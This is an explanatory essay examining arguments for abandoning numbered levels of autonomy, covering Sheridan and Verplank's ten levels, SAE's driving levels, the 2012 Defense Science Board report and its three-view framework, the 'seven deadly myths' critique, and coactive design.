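# Arguments for abandoning discrete levels of autonomy

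## What levels of autonomy are and what they are used for

Levels of autonomy are numbered scales that grade how much of a task a machine does and how much a person does, from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. Many authors call them "levels of automation". The best-known early scale, from 1978, was for undersea robots, and similar scales now cover cars, trains and military systems. Since 2012, a US defence advisory board, some researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and some social scientists have argued for abandoning these scales because they think the numbers mislead designers, buyers and the public. Other researchers would rather refine the scales, and many regulators rely on them because simple categories make it easier to specify who must do what. The question is whether engineers, companies and governments should drop numbered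 levels of autonomy, and for which purposes.

### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank wrote that they had neither the devices nor the understanding to build a robot that could do such work alone. So they described levels between all-human and all-machine operation, hoping to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. They also proposed supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and then monitors it.

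Later authors often cite the 1978 report but print a much shorter version of its table. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the usual short form in 2000, in a paper that also sorted automated functions into four stages. Its ten levels are these:

1. The computer gives no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
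3. The computer narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. The computer suggests a single alternative.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer acts automatically unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.
7. The computer acts automatically and must then inform the human.
8. The computer acts automatically and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts automatically and itself determines whether to inform the human.
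10. The computer makes all decisions and acts on them, ignoring the human.

From Level 2 upwards, the human barely appears except to approve, veto or receive a message. The original three-page table listed the human's functions in a column beside the computer's, with arrows between the two. Level 6 shows the difference. Johnson and colleagues reprinted it with one change, adding the last row below from Level 8 so that one example would contain every basic element. They considered the change harmless because a footnote in the original allowed for other variations.

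| Human's function | | Computer's function |
|---|---|---|
| Request options | → | Get options |
| Request that the computer select an action | → | Select action |
| Approve action | → | Start action |
| Request a report (added from Level 8) | → | Tell the human what it did (added from Level 8) |

The arrows show cause and effect. The human starts the exchange, and what the computer does depends on what the human has done. Level 6 is a little above the middle of the short list, but its autonomy looks different in the table. As Johnson and colleagues point out, the computer does all of the task work, which would make it fully autonomous in one sense, but it works entirely at the human's direction, which would leave it with no autonomy in another. Even the full table leaves out a stop function, although its description of Level 6 has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop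 it".

The short form also dropped the table's title, in which Sheridan and Verplank had specified that the levels were for "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore meant full autonomy over one such step, such as choosing a single arm movement, but not necessarily over a whole dive. Researchers later applied the scale to all the activity of teams of people and machines. Sheridan afterwards remarked that readers had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

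Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, calls any framework of autonomy levels a "convenient parsing" of the many ways in which humans and automation can interact, and compares automation to a subordinate who books travel. The subordinate has more autonomy if the boss can say "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" without specifying the airline, website and hotel, if the boss doesn't have to approve each booking, or if the subordinate can make $5,000 decisions rather than $100 ones. Sheridan's ten levels track only the approvals, which Miller calls the level of authority. They carry little information about which tasks the machine is doing or what resources it controls, so a program that picks an aircraft seat and a program that plans the whole trip could both be at Level 7.

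### The six driving levels

The scale most drivers have come across is from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial vehicle industries, issued the first edition in 2014. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), the document began as a common technical vocabulary and only later included the human roles in automated driving.

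The April 2021 edition is still current, though probably not for much longer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). ISO has marked it for revision, and in September 2026 it was still current and under review. DIN, the German standards institute, lists August 2023 as the start of work on a successor in its project entry for the text.

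SAE grades a system by how much of the "dynamic driving task" it performs. This task includes steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events, but not choosing a destination or departure time. The grade also depends on who performs the "fallback" when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. Fallback means either taking over the driving or bringing the vehicle to a low-risk state, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

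- Level 0, No Driving Automation: the driver does all the driving, even if the car can brake by itself in an emergency.
- Level 1, Driver Assistance: the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2, Partial Driving Automation: the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3, Conditional Driving Automation: the system does all the driving under set conditions, and a person must be ready to take over on request.
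- Level 4, High Driving Automation: the system does all the driving under set conditions and performs the fallback itself.
- Level 5, Full Driving Automation: the system does all the driving and the fallback wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

Five yes-or-no questions produce these categories: whether the system steers or controls speed, whether it does both at once, whether it also watches the road and responds, whether it also performs the fallback, and whether it works only under certain conditions. The third makes the largest difference to the person in the driver's seat, who must constantly supervise a Level 2 system but does not have to supervise a Level 3 system.

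The standard assigns a level to whichever function is switched on, and one car may have several: Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. "A Level 3 car" is therefore a loose expression. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the function to do, and SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could establish or verify a level from outside. If a person using a Level 3 system falls asleep, the system remains at Level 3 and the sleeper is still formally the one who is ready to take over. A Level 4 prototype likewise stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

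SAE avoids the word "autonomous" altogether, partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside communication, and partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands and do not govern themselves.

### Ranks, roles and conditions

Categories can be numbered without being ranked, as bus routes are. A nominal scale has categories that differ in kind but have no order, such as blood groups. An ordinal scale ranks its categories without fixing the distance between them, just as the finishing order of a race shows who came second but not by how much. Both scales allow one to count how many cars offer each category, but only an ordinal scale allows one to call a category higher than another. Neither supports an average, because an average needs equal steps between categories.

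SAE classifies its driving levels as nominal and rules out fractions such as 2.5. The ten levels of 1978 look ordinal, and authors who reprint them often label the two ends "low" and "high". Johnson and colleagues doubt that this order holds. A computer that only fetches options seems to have less autonomy than one that selects among them, but it may have more influence over the outcome if it filters the options first and the human has no other way of learning what was left out.

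Engineers use the term allocation for deciding which parts of a task go to the human and which to the machine. On this view, a level of autonomy is a name for one particular allocation. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, break the control of a system into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. When a phone proposes three routes and the driver picks one and drives it, the phone has generated the options and the driver has selected one and carried it out. Designers traditionally gave each task either to the human or to the machine. Intermediate levels appealed to researchers as a way to keep operators involved, so that they would know what was going on and their performance would suffer less from being out of the loop.

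The allocation does not specify where and when it applies. For driving, this is described by the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds, lighting and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A traffic-jam system might have a domain limited to crowded motorways with controlled access. The domain can matter more than the level. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, whereas a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE states that a system's role and its conditions are independent, and that the taxonomy combines them into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description therefore needs both the level and the domain, except at Levels 0 and 5.

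### Four jobs for one scale

A numbered scale can describe a system, guide its design, serve as a roadmap for development, and classify systems for law and the public. SAE gives four purposes for its levels: clarifying the driver's role, settling the scope of laws and standards, providing a framework for technical specifications, and saving time in communication. These purposes cover three of those uses fairly well but don't include serving as a roadmap.

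The most direct evidence of how people use the driving levels in practice comes from Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*. They held a three-hour workshop in 2023 with seven experts from universities, public bodies and the car industry, then looked at media coverage and owners' manuals. Seven people, all based in Europe, can show that a use exists but not how common it is.

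The most modest use of levels is to describe a system. A buyer can ask a dealer for "Level 2" and expect to discuss lane support and adaptive cruise control. The label works if both understand roughly the same thing by it, even if it leaves out a great deal. Manufacturers seem to recognize the limits of this shorthand. Kim and colleagues checked the manuals of six Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, and found brand names but no SAE levels.

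A scale that guides design must also help an engineer choose. Sheridan and Verplank used their levels to lay out a designer's options, and Johnson and colleagues describe how later roboticists treated "finding the appropriate level of autonomy" as the design problem. Some built systems that change level while running, under names such as adjustable autonomy and sliding autonomy. According to Kim and colleagues, development teams at carmakers use the levels only to agree on a rough goal for a new model, then switch to discussing specific features.

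That rough goal already comes close to a roadmap. When a company announces that it has reached Level 2 and will offer Level 3 next year, it is treating the levels as stages of development. A roadmap needs an ordinal scale whose order matches the direction in which development ought to go. A purely nominal scale cannot serve this purpose, however carefully its categories are defined.

A legislator who wants different requirements for supervised and unsupervised systems must be able to place each system in exactly one category. For this purpose, it does not matter whether Level 4 is better than Level 2. Policymakers also use the levels to explain automated vehicles to the public, but Kim and colleagues found that they too tend to switch to specific features and requirements when they write detailed rules.

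Because these uses make different demands on the levels, an objection to one need not defeat the others. If a critic shows that moving from Level 2 to Level 3 is no improvement, that weakens the case for using the levels as a roadmap, but it does not affect a rule that requires Level 2 drivers to watch the road. Similarly, SAE's admission that nobody can verify a level by testing is a problem for a regulator who has to check a manufacturer's claim, but it hardly matters to the manufacturer's own engineers, who know what they set out to build.

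The four uses are harder to separate in practice, because the same numbers serve all of them. Some suppliers now advertise "Level 2+" systems, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel but are still Level 2, so the driver must supervise. The suppliers use the plus sign to present the product as more advanced, although the category is about who watches the road. So when a law uses the same numbers that buyers see in advertisements, evidence that buyers misread them also counts against using them in law.

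## The Defense Science Board's case for replacing levels

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), to give up levels of autonomy and plan its machines another way. The Board is a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent, non-binding advice. A task force led by Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory prepared the report. The ten other members included academics, retired senior officers and people from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. One of them, David Woods of Ohio State University, later wrote "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" (2013) with Jeffrey Bradshaw and others. That paper draws on the report in its own attack on levels.

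In March 2010, the under secretary in charge of buying equipment asked the task force to find out how ready the technology was, where the military could use autonomy more aggressively, what new weaknesses it might bring and what stood in its way. The request did not mention levels. The task force came across them when it found that the armed services, and sometimes separate groups within one service, were spending a great deal of time and money on defining autonomy. *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013), a survey for the research organization MITRE, likewise describes working groups and steering committees that had debated autonomy and its levels for several years.

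The task force also wanted the department to buy autonomy software separately from vehicles, develop new ways of testing it, coordinate research across the services and watch what adversaries were doing. The recommendation on levels comes first in the summary, but its wording varies. The summary list tells the department to "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy". Two pages later, the task force wants it to abandon the use of levels and replace them with a framework. In the technical chapter and the co-chairs' slides of June 2012 (the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, 2012), the advice is to abandon "efforts to define levels of autonomy". These recommendations differ because a department could stop arguing about definitions and keep using a scale it already has. The task force probably meant the strongest version, since the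 section explaining its reasons has "Replace" in its heading.

### What the task force had against levels

The Defense Science Board treated autonomy as a capability of the people and the machine together, whereas many of the definitions its task force found treated it as a component that an engineer could add to a vehicle. For working purposes, the Board counted any capability that someone delegates to a machine as autonomous. On this view, a designer has to decide what the human does, what the computer does and how each keeps track of the other. A level mostly describes how much the computer does. A team working towards the next level will therefore concentrate on the computer functions that level requires, and may neglect the displays and tools that show operators whether the machine is still following the mission's priorities. Operators who lack those tools have little reason to trust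 the machine. This criticism applies more to the short list of ten levels than to the original 1978 table, which also has a column for the human.

A mission also involves many functions at once, and each can have its own division of labour. A drone might follow a programmed route by itself while software suggests which object in the video deserves a closer look and a human alone decides whether to fire. On the short list, the navigation would be at Level 7 or above, the suggestion at Level 4 and the firing at Level 1, so no single level describes the whole drone. The division can also change during a mission, such as when a pilot takes over for the landing. According to the task force, people who read the scale as a description of whole vehicles wrongly conclude that a class of vehicles can work at one level for an entire mission.

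This is the strongest objection because it follows from what a level is and needs no field data. Sheridan and Verplank themselves meant their levels for single steps. But the objection still allows levels that apply to one function at a time, as SAE's do. It also counts against the task force's own description of autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to high-level supervision. A continuum is still a single line, and if the drone's functions all have different allocations, the drone has no single position on it.

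Using levels as a development roadmap can produce brittle systems, which work well in the conditions their designers expected and fail badly outside them. If the department sets a milestone for a level of autonomy that requires certain computer functions, the contractor builds those functions. Real missions also depend on less visible functions, such as noticing that a plan no longer fits the situation, and these may never get built if no milestone requires them. People then have to do that work themselves. The task force expected such designs to need more staff, to be vulnerable when something unforeseen happens, and to adapt poorly to new missions. It wanted milestones that describe what the human and the machine can achieve together.

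Finally, the task force objected that talk of levels encouraged an "us versus the computer" attitude and fears of machines without limits, and that these fears were keeping useful software out of service. A scale that ends with a computer ignoring the human gives commanders an alarming picture of where development is heading. The task force argued that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier, sailor, airman or marine is. A soldier acts on orders and within limits, and people supervise every machine to some degree.

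### Three views in place of one number

The task force proposed replacing levels with a "reference framework" of three views of a system, which managers and engineers would use when writing its requirements, designing it and reviewing it. The task force offered the framework as a candidate for the department to refine.

The echelon view covers who uses the system and what each user must decide at three layers of command, or echelons. A pilot and a sensor operator control one aircraft and its cameras. A section leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles. A mission commander assesses the wider situation, assigns resources and prepares for things going wrong. The co-chairs' Defense Science Board slides spread about a dozen functions across these layers and note that moving any function from a human to a computer affects performance, cost and staffing.

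The timeline view splits a mission into a beginning, a middle and an end, because the best division of labour between people and software may differ between them. Software might plan the route before takeoff, watch for failures during the flight and sort the data on the way home. Developers had concentrated on routine work in the middle, such as following a planned route.

The trade-space view deals with the side effects of autonomy. The task force compared autonomy to a balloon. More autonomy can expand what a system can do, but five trade-offs can "pop the balloon" if designers ignore them.

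| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What goes wrong if they neglect it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best performance in expected conditions against the ability to cope with surprises | The system becomes brittle, and staffing and training cost more than promised |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently against checking thoroughly that it still makes sense | The system keeps to a plan that events have overtaken |
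| Impact | Concentrating decisions and action in one unit against spreading them over several | Coordination takes too many people, or the centre micromanages |
| Perspectives | A close view of one place against a wide view of the whole area | Data piles up and decisions slow down |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals against long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down, and units shift risk or blame to one another |

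(Anyone who goes to the original should know that its one-line definitions of impact and perspectives are the wrong way round. The longer explanations have them as they are here.)

The drone example falls under fitness. The military had planned to use drones for reconnaissance, surveillance and finding targets, and expected to fly about 20 orbits, each of which keeps an area under watch around the clock. Commanders then wanted continuous sensor coverage of whole areas, and demand rose to 85 orbits. The system's designers had not allowed for that many, so the military made up the difference with more people. The task force found that it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol, and at that rate 85 patrols would need 14,450. The Air Force called staffing its unmanned aircraft its most critical personnel problem.

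The Predator, an armed surveillance drone, also illustrates other trade-offs. It collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts to go through it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. This is a failure in the perspectives trade-off, because there were plenty of close views but too little help in finding the ones that mattered. On the responsibility trade-off, the task force wrote that 30% of the Predator's operating costs could be reduced if the aircraft took off and landed by itself.

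### One mission seen three ways

Suppose a drone has to watch a supply road for people planting bombs, which was an important use of drones in Iraq and Afghanistan.

From the echelon view, the pilot and sensor operator need the aircraft to stay on its route and the camera to stay on the road. Software can fly between waypoints and monitor the engine so that they can concentrate on judging what the camera shows. Their section leader has to decide which of several drones watches each stretch of road and which takes over when another runs low on fuel. A planning program could propose a schedule for the leader to correct. The mission commander has to decide whether watching the road is still more important than a new request from troops elsewhere. In 2012 most autonomy in service helped people at the pilot's echelon, while commanders' staffs often still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of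 targets largely by hand.

On the timeline, the mission begins before takeoff, when software plans a route and a fallback in case the radio link fails, and the commander limits what the aircraft may do. The drone takes off automatically and circles for six hours. Then its camera picks up two men digging beside the road, and the original plan no longer fits. The software can alert people and calculate whether there is enough fuel to follow the men, but people now have to take the lead. A human makes any decision about a strike, which the task force regarded as essential. Afterwards the aircraft flies home, sorts its video on the way and lands by itself.

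The five trade-offs all come up in the minutes after the men appear:

- Fitness: a flight plan that saves every possible litre may leave no reserve for a chase.
- Plans: a program that checks only whether the aircraft is on its route will report no problem while the men drive away.
- Impact: a second drone could help, but another section controls it, and somebody has to arrange the handover.
- Perspectives: a camera that follows the men no longer shows the road.
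- Responsibility: a strike would stop two people from planting bombs tonight, whereas following them might lead to the person who makes the bombs.

A design team that worked through the framework's three views would know that its drone needs a fuel reserve, a way to detect that the plan has failed, and a good display for when people take over. The team could not have learned any of this from the label "Level 6". But two competent teams could work through the same views and design different drones, and the framework provides no way to rank them. It also doesn't produce a category that a contract or rule could refer to. The framework helps with design, as the task force intended, but does little for the other purposes people use levels for.

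### How far the evidence goes

The task force worked from briefings, site visits and existing studies. It heard 24 briefings, six of them from defence contractors, and finished gathering information in October 2011. That is a reasonable way to learn how a large organization behaves, and it put the task force in a good position to see that the services were spending money on definitions, but it is a poor way to find out whether levels cause bad designs. A better test would compare projects that followed a roadmap of levels with similar projects that did not, and the task force made no such comparison. It reviewed many studies of levels that the department had paid for, but the section that rejects them has a single footnote, to a 1992 book by Sheridan, and names no project that went wrong because of a roadmap.

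The drone figures don't fill this gap. In its chapter on acquisition, the Defense Science Board says the crews were large because troops used the aircraft in ways nobody had planned, and because the military had rushed the aircraft into combat as remotely piloted prototypes, with little thought about which functions a computer could take over. A roadmap of levels plays no part in this explanation. The Predator needed so many people partly because its designers had paid so little attention to autonomy of any kind. The example supports the framework, since it is good evidence that designers should think about surprises and staffing from the start, but it is hardly evidence against levels. The task force also mentions deaths from friendly fire in connection with more autonomous weapons, but it does not trace those to levels either.

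The task force conceded that Sheridan's levels were a vocabulary for describing the state of interaction between human and machine at a given moment in a mission, and complained that later planners had misread them as stages of increasing difficulty. If so, planners should stop using the levels as a roadmap, but engineers who use them to describe what the human and the machine are each doing at a particular time are using them as intended. The task force's reasons therefore support a narrower recommendation than the one it made.

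The task force could reply that a tool almost everyone misuses is a bad tool, whatever its inventor intended. This is fair, and Sheridan's own remark that readers took the levels more seriously than expected gives it some support. People do tend to aim for the higher numbers on a scale from one to ten. But this is a claim about how people behave, and it needs evidence of how often they misread the scale and whether a clear warning would help, while the task force had only its impressions of one department.

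The report still uses the word "level" itself. A sentence in its chapter on testing begins "As the level of autonomy increases", and elsewhere it mentions a "level of automation" that larger drones sometimes have. Neither phrase refers to a numbered scale, so neither contradicts the report's case against levels. But they do suggest that people will keep comparing machines as more or less autonomous after the official scale is gone, and may do so less carefully without one.

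The task force thought that the military used too little autonomy, and listed automatic takeoff and landing, waypoint navigation, path planning and automatic return after a lost radio link as proven techniques that the services neglected. When the report came out, the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* presented it as a call for more autonomy and left out the recommendation on levels. The task force's support for autonomy also underlies its objection that levels make commanders nervous, since nervous commanders turn down useful machines. Someone who thinks that commanders ought to be nervous about some of these machines could count the same effect in favour of levels.

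### What the Pentagon did next

The department took up the framework more readily than the ban. Later in 2012 it issued a directive on autonomy in weapons that does not use a scale of levels. Grabowski and Rajkowski wrote the following spring that the Board had tried to "break the cycle of definitions". They highlighted two ways it had changed direction, by treating autonomy as a capability of the larger system and by separating the software from the vehicle.

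The task force had complained about time and money wasted on competing definitions, but more definitions appeared within four years. In 2013 the Air Force Research Laboratory defined autonomous systems by their ability to respond to situations that nobody had programmed or anticipated, and the Pentagon's Autonomy Community of Interest, which coordinates research across the services, adopted this definition. The Board then produced its own, described below.

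*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the Community of Interest's plans to a defence industry conference in March 2015. An early slide repeats the Board's three views and adds that neither the warfighter nor the machine is truly autonomous, but the call to abandon levels is missing. The task force might still have liked the roadmap's structure, which sorts $149 million of research for the 2015 budget year mainly into four technical areas: machine perception and reasoning, interaction between humans and machines, teams of many machines, and testing. These areas are not ranked, so the Pentagon had at least one autonomy roadmap that did not depend on a scale of levels. But the roadmap still uses levels in a looser sense. Bornstein wanted human-machine systems that could adjust their "level of authority" to the situation, and listed a "dynamically changing level of interaction" among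 the hard problems.

The Board's next study, the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), was the work of a different panel, which concluded that the department had to accelerate its use of autonomy to stay ahead of its adversaries. The study introduces autonomy without a numbered scale, defining it as the result of delegating a decision to an entity that may act within set boundaries. Citing Bradshaw, Woods and their co-authors, the panel preferred the term "autonomous capabilities" because no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. It divided systems into two unordered categories, autonomy at rest for software that plans or advises and autonomy in motion for robots and vehicles.

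Unlike the 2012 task force, the panel also required an autonomous system to be able to compose and choose among different courses of action by itself. It classed a system that only followed fixed rules as automated. A simple autopilot that flies a fixed route would be autonomous under the 2012 definition, because someone has delegated the flying to it, but not under the 2016 definition. After dropping levels, the Board had introduced a threshold, and people can argue about whether a particular product meets it for just as long as they could about the product's level.

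The Air Force's position in 2019 was more mixed. Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019) repeated and endorsed the Board's advice in *Autonomous Horizons*, a long study from the office of the service's chief scientist. They agreed that it was difficult to define levels that help anyone design or analyse a system, and they declined to define autonomy formally. Instead, they wrote that an airman should be able to tell a machine what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, but not how.

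Zacharias and colleagues then returned to levels in the chapter on fitting systems to people. They called the scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 one of the more successful of its kind, and reproduced a modified version. The scheme grades automation from low to high separately for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system can therefore have four levels at once, which addresses part of the Board's objection about simultaneous functions. The same chapter describes an Air Force project for controlling several drones with a range of "control levels". At one extreme, the operator steers a vehicle by hand. In between, the operator specifies every detail of a "play", a prepared task such as watching a building. At the other extreme, the operator names only the play and the place, and software selects the vehicle and the route. The operator can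 change the level at any time, depending on the task or how far the software deserves trust. These levels describe who does what at a given moment, which is close to how the 2012 task force thought Sheridan had meant levels to be used.

The recommendations went further and brought back something like a roadmap. Zacharias and colleagues wanted future systems to be flexible in the tasks they take on, the roles they play towards people and other machines, and the methods they use to solve a problem. For each of these, they set a lower limit (a machine with one fixed task, role or method) and an upper limit, and called for a well-defined path of increasing levels between the two. So a 2019 Air Force study that endorsed the Board's advice also proposed three scales in place of one. A machine can rank high on one scale and low on another, which is an improvement on a single number. But all three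 scales grade the machine, and the Board's first objection to levels was that they focus people on the computer when they should be looking at how it works with its operator.

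## The "seven deadly myths" and the case against a single scale

The 2019 Air Force study asked for three scales, conceding that one number is not enough to describe a machine. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, with David Woods, had already gone further. It argued that people use "autonomy" for two different properties, and that a machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. If this is right, redrawing the boundaries between levels won't help, because there is no single quantity for the levels to divide.

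The article is an essay and reports no experiment of its own. It attacks seven beliefs:

1. Autonomy has a single dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are a useful scientific basis for development roadmaps.
3. Autonomy is a "widget", a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. Autonomous systems really are autonomous.
5. Once a machine is fully autonomous, it no longer needs to collaborate with people.
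6. Machines with more autonomy simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

In their third and fourth myths, Bradshaw and colleagues repeat complaints made by the Defense Science Board. They add to the fourth that even a thermostat looks autonomous when its task is simple and its surroundings are mild, but that it would fail outdoors in Antarctica.

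The remaining myths concern what happens to people's work. The US Navy had hoped that more autonomous machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that a coworker who performs every task perfectly alone but can't coordinate with anyone is a nuisance on a fast-moving job. Even when automation works well, it changes the job. Writing an essay on a computer is faster than writing it with a pencil, but it takes different skills. Automation also may not lighten anyone's workload, because organizations tend to use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. Woods and Erik Hollnagel call this the "law of stretched systems".

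### Two meanings of autonomy

Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is how far a machine is able to do its task without help. In French, a person who can live independently is *autonome* in this sense. Self-directedness is how far a machine is allowed to act without outside control, which is the sense used in "autonomous region". Neither guarantees the other. A teenager may be able to cook dinner but not allowed to use the stove, and a government can grant a region autonomy that the region lacks the money to use.

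The two senses are not always easy to separate. Bradshaw and colleagues interpret other researchers' definition of an autonomous program, as one that generates its own goals, as a definition of self-sufficiency. But it seems to describe self-directedness at least as well.

Their chart puts self-sufficiency on the horizontal axis and self-directedness on the vertical. Each corner has its own problem:

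| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine do things it cannot do well | Poor understanding: the machine is capable and free to act, but people can't follow what it is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do most of the work | Under-reliance: the machine could do more than people let it do |

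NASA's early Mars rovers illustrate under-reliance. They had advanced capabilities for acting by themselves, but the consequences of a failure were so serious that NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them. Better software alone would not have changed this, because the limit was how much NASA was willing to let the rovers do. NASA's caution may have been justified, since nobody could go to Mars to repair a rover, but the chart has no axis for how serious a mistake would be.

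Bradshaw and colleagues advise designers to raise both properties together. Even then, a machine can do a great deal without its operators being able to tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Woods calls such machines "strong silent automation".

### Two machines that change places

Suppose an engineer scores two machines out of 10 for self-sufficiency and self-directedness. The first is a planetary rover that finds its way over rough ground and manages its own battery, but whose engineers approve every move. The second is a robot lawnmower that starts on a timer without anyone's approval and regularly gets stuck in the flower beds. The rover scores higher for self-sufficiency and the mower for self-directedness.

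| | Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | Combined score, equal weights | Combined score, 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Mower | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

The rover is the more autonomous machine if self-sufficiency and self-directedness have equal weight, but the mower is if self-sufficiency counts for 30% and self-directedness for 70%. If *w* is the weight on self-sufficiency and 1 − *w* the weight on self-directedness, the rover scores 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 6*w*, and the mower scores 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 3*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 4/9, about 44%, and the rover scores higher when *w* is above that.

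If each of two machines is better on one property, their ranking depends on how much weight each property gets. Putting all the weight on one property ranks one machine higher, and putting it all on the other reverses the order, so the order must change somewhere in between. More careful testing can't determine the right weights, because they depend on what the person ranking the machines cares about. A buyer who wants to cut staff and an inspector who worries about accidents could reasonably choose different weights.

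The overall ranking also depends on how the scores are spaced. Suppose a second engineer agrees that the mower is more self-directed than the rover but gives the mower a 9 instead of a 7. With equal weights, the mower now scores 6.5 and ranks above the rover, although neither the weights nor the order on either property has changed. If the scores are only ordinal, neither engineer's spacing is better than the other's.

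Some comparisons are still valid. If a new rover scored 9 and 5, no choice of weights could put it below the old one. A scale that openly measures only one property is also valid. On the short list of ten levels, the rover is at Level 5, because people approve its moves, and the mower is at Level 7 or above. That order is correct if the list measures authority, as Miller thought. It misleads only people who take it as a measure of capability, as someone using the list as a development roadmap is likely to do.

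### Seven more reasons against levels

Bradshaw and colleagues could have relied on their rejection of a single dimension to dismiss the second myth, but they treated it separately because they thought it was so pervasive. They quote the Board's reasons, report that its task force was unanimous in finding the definitions irrelevant to real problems, and add seven reasons of their own. Woods had been a member of that task force, so the report of unanimity is first-hand, but it is evidence only of what the members thought.

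Four of the reasons concern whether levels describe machines correctly:

- Levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent, so that reasoning, deciding, acting and coordinating with others all look like interchangeable pieces that a machine can take over one by one.
- Levels are not consistently ordinal. It isn't always clear which of two actions is "higher", and one machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation.
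- Autonomy depends on the task, the goals and the context, so engineers cannot automate a function well without understanding all three.
- Levels encourage people to oversimplify, for example by picturing activities as a sequence when they happen at the same time.

The lack of a consistent order does the most damage to roadmaps. The objection about context is weaker against the driving levels, because SAE expects people to state the operational design domain along with the level. People do oversimplify complex systems, but Bradshaw and colleagues offer no evidence that those who use levels do it more than those who don't.

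The other three reasons are about what levels leave out. Levels don't help people and machines support each other's work, which takes more than dividing up the tasks. They are not "human-centred", so designers have to add the requirement that people can use, understand and observe the machine. And they give designers too little guidance on turning an analysis of people's work into software. These are good reasons for a designer to want more than a level, but weaker reasons for abandoning levels, because a label can be useful without doing any of this. For example, a hospital needs to know a patient's blood group, even though it gives a surgeon almost no help in deciding how to operate.

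### One line or two

The Board and Bradshaw and colleagues both want to abandon levels, but they disagree about how people should think of autonomy instead. The Board would replace the ten levels with a continuum, but the rover and the mower would each still need a position on it, and nobody could agree which should be higher. Bradshaw and colleagues reject any single scale, whether continuous or divided into levels, though they praise the Board's report warmly and don't mention this difference. The Board's three views of a system don't depend on a continuum, so a reader can accept most of its practical advice and still reject its description of autonomy.

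The two-dimensional account has a similar weakness. Both axes run from low to high, and designers are supposed to move up the diagonal, so a manager could number ten points along it and have a roadmap of levels again. The best reply comes from the article's fourth myth. If self-sufficiency always depends on the situation, a rover has one score on flat sand and another on a steep slope, so it occupies many points on the chart and cannot be assigned a single level. But this also makes the chart hard to use for measurement, and Bradshaw and colleagues provide no method for scoring either axis. The chart works better as a prompt to check whether people are letting a particular machine do more, or less, than it can.

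### Coactive design

The same researchers proposed an alternative in *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014). Their method starts from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other during a shared task. Reliance is "hard" when the work cannot continue without it, as when a robot that can't open doors needs someone to open them. "Soft" reliance is optional but useful, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Task allocation usually covers only the hard kind.

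Help also creates new needs. A guide dog makes up for its owner's inability to see, but now the owner has to tell the dog where to go. A designer who gives a function to a machine therefore has to check what the people will need in return. Johnson and colleagues look for three things:

- Observability: each party can see what matters about the other's state and about what the other knows of the task, the team and the surroundings.
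- Predictability: each party acts predictably enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, through orders, suggestions or warnings.

All three work in both directions, so a robot may also need to observe the person. The designer aims for enough of each, since too much information can be as bad as too little.

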